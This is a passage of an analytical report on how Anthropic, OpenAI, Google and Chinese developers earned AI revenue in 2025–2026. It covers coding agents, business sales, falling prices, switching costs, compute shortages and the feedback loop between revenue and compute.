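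The forecast was right that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI, but it greatly underestimated Anthropic's growth. Applied to the figures for the end of 2025, Epoch AI's growth rates put OpenAI at about $43 billion and Anthropic at about $34 billion by the end of July. OpenAI reached just over $40 billion, while Anthropic reached $65 billion, nearly twice the projection. Epoch AI had warned that its interval covered only the noise in past data, so the interval did not allow for a sudden change in demand.

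### Claude Code, Cowork and the models underneath

Most explanations of Anthropic's growth start with Claude Code, the coding agent that reads a project's files, edits them and runs tests. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook called it the biggest catalyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Anthropic also sells Cowork, a similar agent for office work. In *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*, 龙 attributes Anthropic's rush to buy compute directly to the explosive growth of these two products.

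Claude Code made up a fairly small part of Anthropic's sales, at least at first. Its run rate passed $2.5 billion in February 2026, when the whole company's was between $9 billion and $19 billion. Anthropic also earns money when other companies build Claude into their software, including coding tools such as Cursor that compete with Claude Code. A programmer who prefers Cursor may still be paying for Anthropic's model.

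The timing also suggests that a better model drove Anthropic's growth. Companies were already paying for Claude Code in July 2025, when that growth seemed to be slowing. It took off after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 late that year. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a critical threshold of usefulness around then, which would mean that the product had been ready for some time but needed a better model.

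You and Bye compare this with the launch of ChatGPT. GPT-3 was a niche product that earned OpenAI at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 raised the company's revenue run rate to $1 billion in 2023. The product probably mattered more in this case, because a chat window let people who couldn't program use a language model for the first time. But GPT-4 was also a much better model than GPT-3, and revenue figures don't separate the effect of the better model from that of the chat window.

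A proper test would put the same model into two coding tools and give each tool to a similar group of programmers. The market in the second half of 2026 was roughly the opposite test, since the products stayed broadly the same while the models changed.

In August and September, Anthropic's run rate rose by only about 9%, while OpenAI's rose by about 25%. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weak quarter to a temporary decline in the practical quality of its models relative to rivals'. Users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, Anthropic's retention of customer data made Fable harder for some customers to use, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Anthropic's run rate then rose by 14% in October alone, while OpenAI's stayed flat for two months.

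OpenAI insiders blamed the flat sales largely on GPT-6.2. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it and recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding, although he highly praised the OpenAI feature that lets the model operate a computer. OpenAI had the same sales force and much the same products as in September, so the model is the most plausible explanation for the change.

These episodes are short, and other things changed too. OpenAI had cut prices and focused on business customers. Some people also claim that AI use falls seasonally in the third quarter, but that can't explain why OpenAI grew quickly in the same months.

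OpenAI's sales stalled even though GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first or second on two broad benchmark tests. The model's weak point was software engineering, on which business customers spend heavily. So the model matters a great deal to revenue, but mainly through its performance on the particular work that customers pay for.

### The choice to sell to businesses

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. This helps explain how revenue could grow so fast. A company that pays by usage spends more as soon as its programmers find more work for the agent, without a new sale, while a person with a fixed monthly subscription pays the same however useful the assistant becomes.

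Sacra, which summarises Anthropic's filing, puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%. This means that the customers Anthropic had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total, even after accounting for those who left. Total revenue grew about twelvefold, so these customers probably account for roughly three quarters of current revenue.

Anthropic also earns most of its revenue from relatively few customers. Those that had spent at least $100,000 in the past year brought in $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. The other 40 million or so customers brought in around $230 each. OpenAI has far more users but earns much less from each. Its run rate of $50 billion, divided by 1.2 billion weekly users, comes to about $42 per user a year.

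The strategy carries some risk. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September, though none supplied more than a tenth in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic also depends heavily on revenue from programming. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, warns that the company's revenue base would narrow if spending on coding tools levelled off or spread across many specialised ones.

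The strategy of selling to businesses is also easy to imitate. OpenAI said the run rate of its business sales doubled in the third quarter of 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out at the same time, so the strategy seems to work best for a company that also has a model businesses want.

### What a large audience is worth

Products and distribution have the clearest influence on the number of users. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users. Alphabet said in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. These figures overstate how close Gemini is to ChatGPT, because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once a month, and a weekly count leaves most of them out.

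Gemini gained those users in a year when Google's models slipped down the rankings. Google can put Gemini in front of people through Android phones, its search engine and Chrome, and many of them probably use whatever assistant is already there. Nobody outside Google can say how many would have chosen Gemini if they had needed to look for it. To find out, Google would have to remove Gemini from a random sample of new phones and count how many owners installed it themselves.

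Most of these people want help with everyday questions and writing, for which a slightly better model makes little difference. That helps a developer keep its audience when a rival takes the lead on benchmarks, but also makes improvements harder to charge for. OpenAI is trying to earn more from its audience through advertising, which a spokesperson told Forlini was "scaling rapidly".

Distribution matters for business sales as well. Anthropic reaches many companies through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell Claude to their own cloud customers. These are also three of Anthropic's main suppliers of compute, so a contract for chips can also bring access to customers. The cloud companies profit both from selling compute to Anthropic and from reselling Claude, and they could use that position to favour their own models. Amazon released its own open model, Ergo, in December 2026.

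### Falling prices and cheap Chinese models

David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% every three months. At that rate, a task that costs $1 today will cost about 8 cents in a year. Stewart notes that this price has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

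A developer therefore can't rely for long on revenue from a model that has stopped improving. If it keeps its price constant for a year, rivals will be offering the same performance for about a thirteenth of that price. OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless increased their revenue, because customers have switched to newer models and used them for much more work. Their revenue will keep growing this way only if customers find the newer models worth paying for. Anthropic told investors that it might have to cut its prices.

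Chinese developers compete mainly at the cheap end of the market. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI suggests that they may be aiming for a different balance between capability and price rather than for the best model. Chinese developers make several of the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models through one interface. Epoch AI cautions that this sample is misleading because most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter.

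In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were also adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor as examples and called the trend a security risk.

The Chinese developers earn little from this. In the autumn of 2026, ByteDance's AI revenue was running at about $4 billion a year, Alibaba's at $2.4 billion and Z.ai's at $1.8 billion. Moonshot and DeepSeek each had about $1 billion and MiniMax $0.8 billion. But revenue understates how much people use their models. A company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented chips pays the owner of the chips and may pay the developer nothing. Even when customers do pay the developer, a model that costs a tenth as much as another needs ten times the use to earn the same revenue.

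So far, cheap models have not stopped the leaders from growing. Customers can send routine requests to a cheap model and keep the expensive one for long or difficult jobs. But cheap models can take over more of those jobs as they improve, which is a danger for the leaders. A Chinese model that is seven months behind today can do most of what the best model could do seven months ago, at a much lower price. To keep charging more, the leaders have to keep finding tasks that only their newest models can do.

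### How easily customers change developers

Many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or end their contracts with little or no notice. Kahn reports that by June 2026, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. That is two months of revenue at the run rate Anthropic reached in July. The company has been offering lower prices to customers that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum.

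PitchBook's analysts think customers would find it harder to switch than such contracts suggest. They estimate that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, "but switching costs do not". A large company that has connected Claude to its code and security rules, and whose staff are used to working with it, would need time and money to replace it. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, and PitchBook published it before GPT-6.2 showed how quickly spending could respond to a disappointing model.

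Customers on OpenRouter can and do switch models with very little effort. Google released its Neon model in late November 2026, and by 4 December it was already taking market share there, according to Forlini. But OpenRouter probably attracts customers who like to compare models, and a bank that has spent months approving one supplier will move more slowly.

OpenAI's figures suggest that a developer can lose the lead without losing its existing business. Its run rate nearly doubled between the end of 2025 and August 2026, but its share of the two companies' combined run rate fell from about 70% to 38%. In the autumn its revenue stopped growing but didn't fall. According to Landymore, customers had not increased their spending.

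New spending decided who led because the market was growing so fast. The two companies' combined run rate grew 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. A developer that started with half of that revenue and kept it all, but won nothing new, would have ended up with a seventh of the total. Customers can also place new spending with a different developer without giving up the old one. If the market grew more slowly, existing customers would make up more of it, and switching costs would better protect the leader.

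For now, a lead in this market seems to last months rather than years. High retention figures don't show that customers are loyal, because Anthropic's customers were increasing their spending while its models were mostly among the best available. The weak third quarter, when growth slowed sharply but revenue kept rising, is a better indication of what happens when its models aren't among the best.

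### When a shortage of compute limits the product

Compute also limits what a developer can sell, as Anthropic's outages in the spring of 2026 showed. A product is worse if people can't use it when they need it, even if its model scores well on benchmarks.

The shortage is most severe for the largest models. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents at the same time if they all ran Claude Fable 5. If they all ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, they could support 1.9 billion, more than 30 times as many. A developer with a very large model must therefore own or rent far more hardware to serve the same number of customers, charge much more, or limit each person's use.

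When demand exceeds supply, a developer can find more chips, as Anthropic did at great expense, or get more out of the ones it has. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier, but the cost of serving its customers was only 2.35 times as high, at $2.4 billion. Revenue per dollar spent on serving customers rose from about $1.14 to about $6.80. Better software may have made each answer cheaper to produce, and customers were also willing to pay more for what the newer models could do.

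### Revenue buys compute, and compute improves models

You and Bye describe the same feedback loop between revenue, compute and better models that OpenAI claimed for itself in its April memo. A simple formula shows what keeps the loop going:

next period's revenue = v × (f × this period's revenue + outside money)

Here v is the revenue each dollar of compute brings in, and f is the share of revenue the company spends on compute. Without outside money, revenue grows only if v × f is greater than 1. The formula leaves out the delay between buying compute and earning from it, and it assumes that an extra dollar of compute earns as much as the average one.

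In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue, so v, its revenue per dollar of compute, was about 1.72. At that ratio, spending 58 cents of each dollar again would keep revenue level, and spending 80 cents would make it 1.38 times as large in the next round. To grow faster, Anthropic would need investors' money or more revenue from each dollar of compute.

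Anthropic's growth depended on both buying more compute and earning more from each dollar spent on it. In 2025 it had revenue of $4.5 billion and spent about $6.8 billion on compute, or 66 cents of revenue per dollar. In the first nine months of 2026 it had revenue of $33.2 billion and spent about $19 billion on compute, or $1.75 per dollar. At annual rates, revenue rose almost tenfold, while compute spending rose 3.7-fold and revenue per dollar of compute rose 2.6-fold.

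Anthropic's success then brought it more compute. In December 2025, it told investors that it planned to spend $180 billion on renting servers through 2029. By September 2026, it had signed agreements worth up to $517 billion over about ten years, 龙 reports. Raising money had also become much easier. Its stock market listing in November brought in $81 billion, according to Landymore, enough to build and equip almost two gigawatts of data centre capacity. Revenue was putting Amodei in a position to have the largest data centre as well as the largest revenue, though he had said he would prefer the revenue.

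The loop works less well for OpenAI. It planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter, but earned $10 billion in the third quarter. It therefore needs outside money to keep its compute growing, and in December it was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its valuation. However, a source told Forlini that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last nearly three years at the $45 billion it expected to use up in 2026.

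The loop can also run in reverse. If a rival released a clearly better model and Anthropic's sales fell, its chip bills would stay much the same and take up a growing share of its revenue. The company could then afford less research just when it needed a better model. It has warned investors that its growth will slow, possibly sharply.
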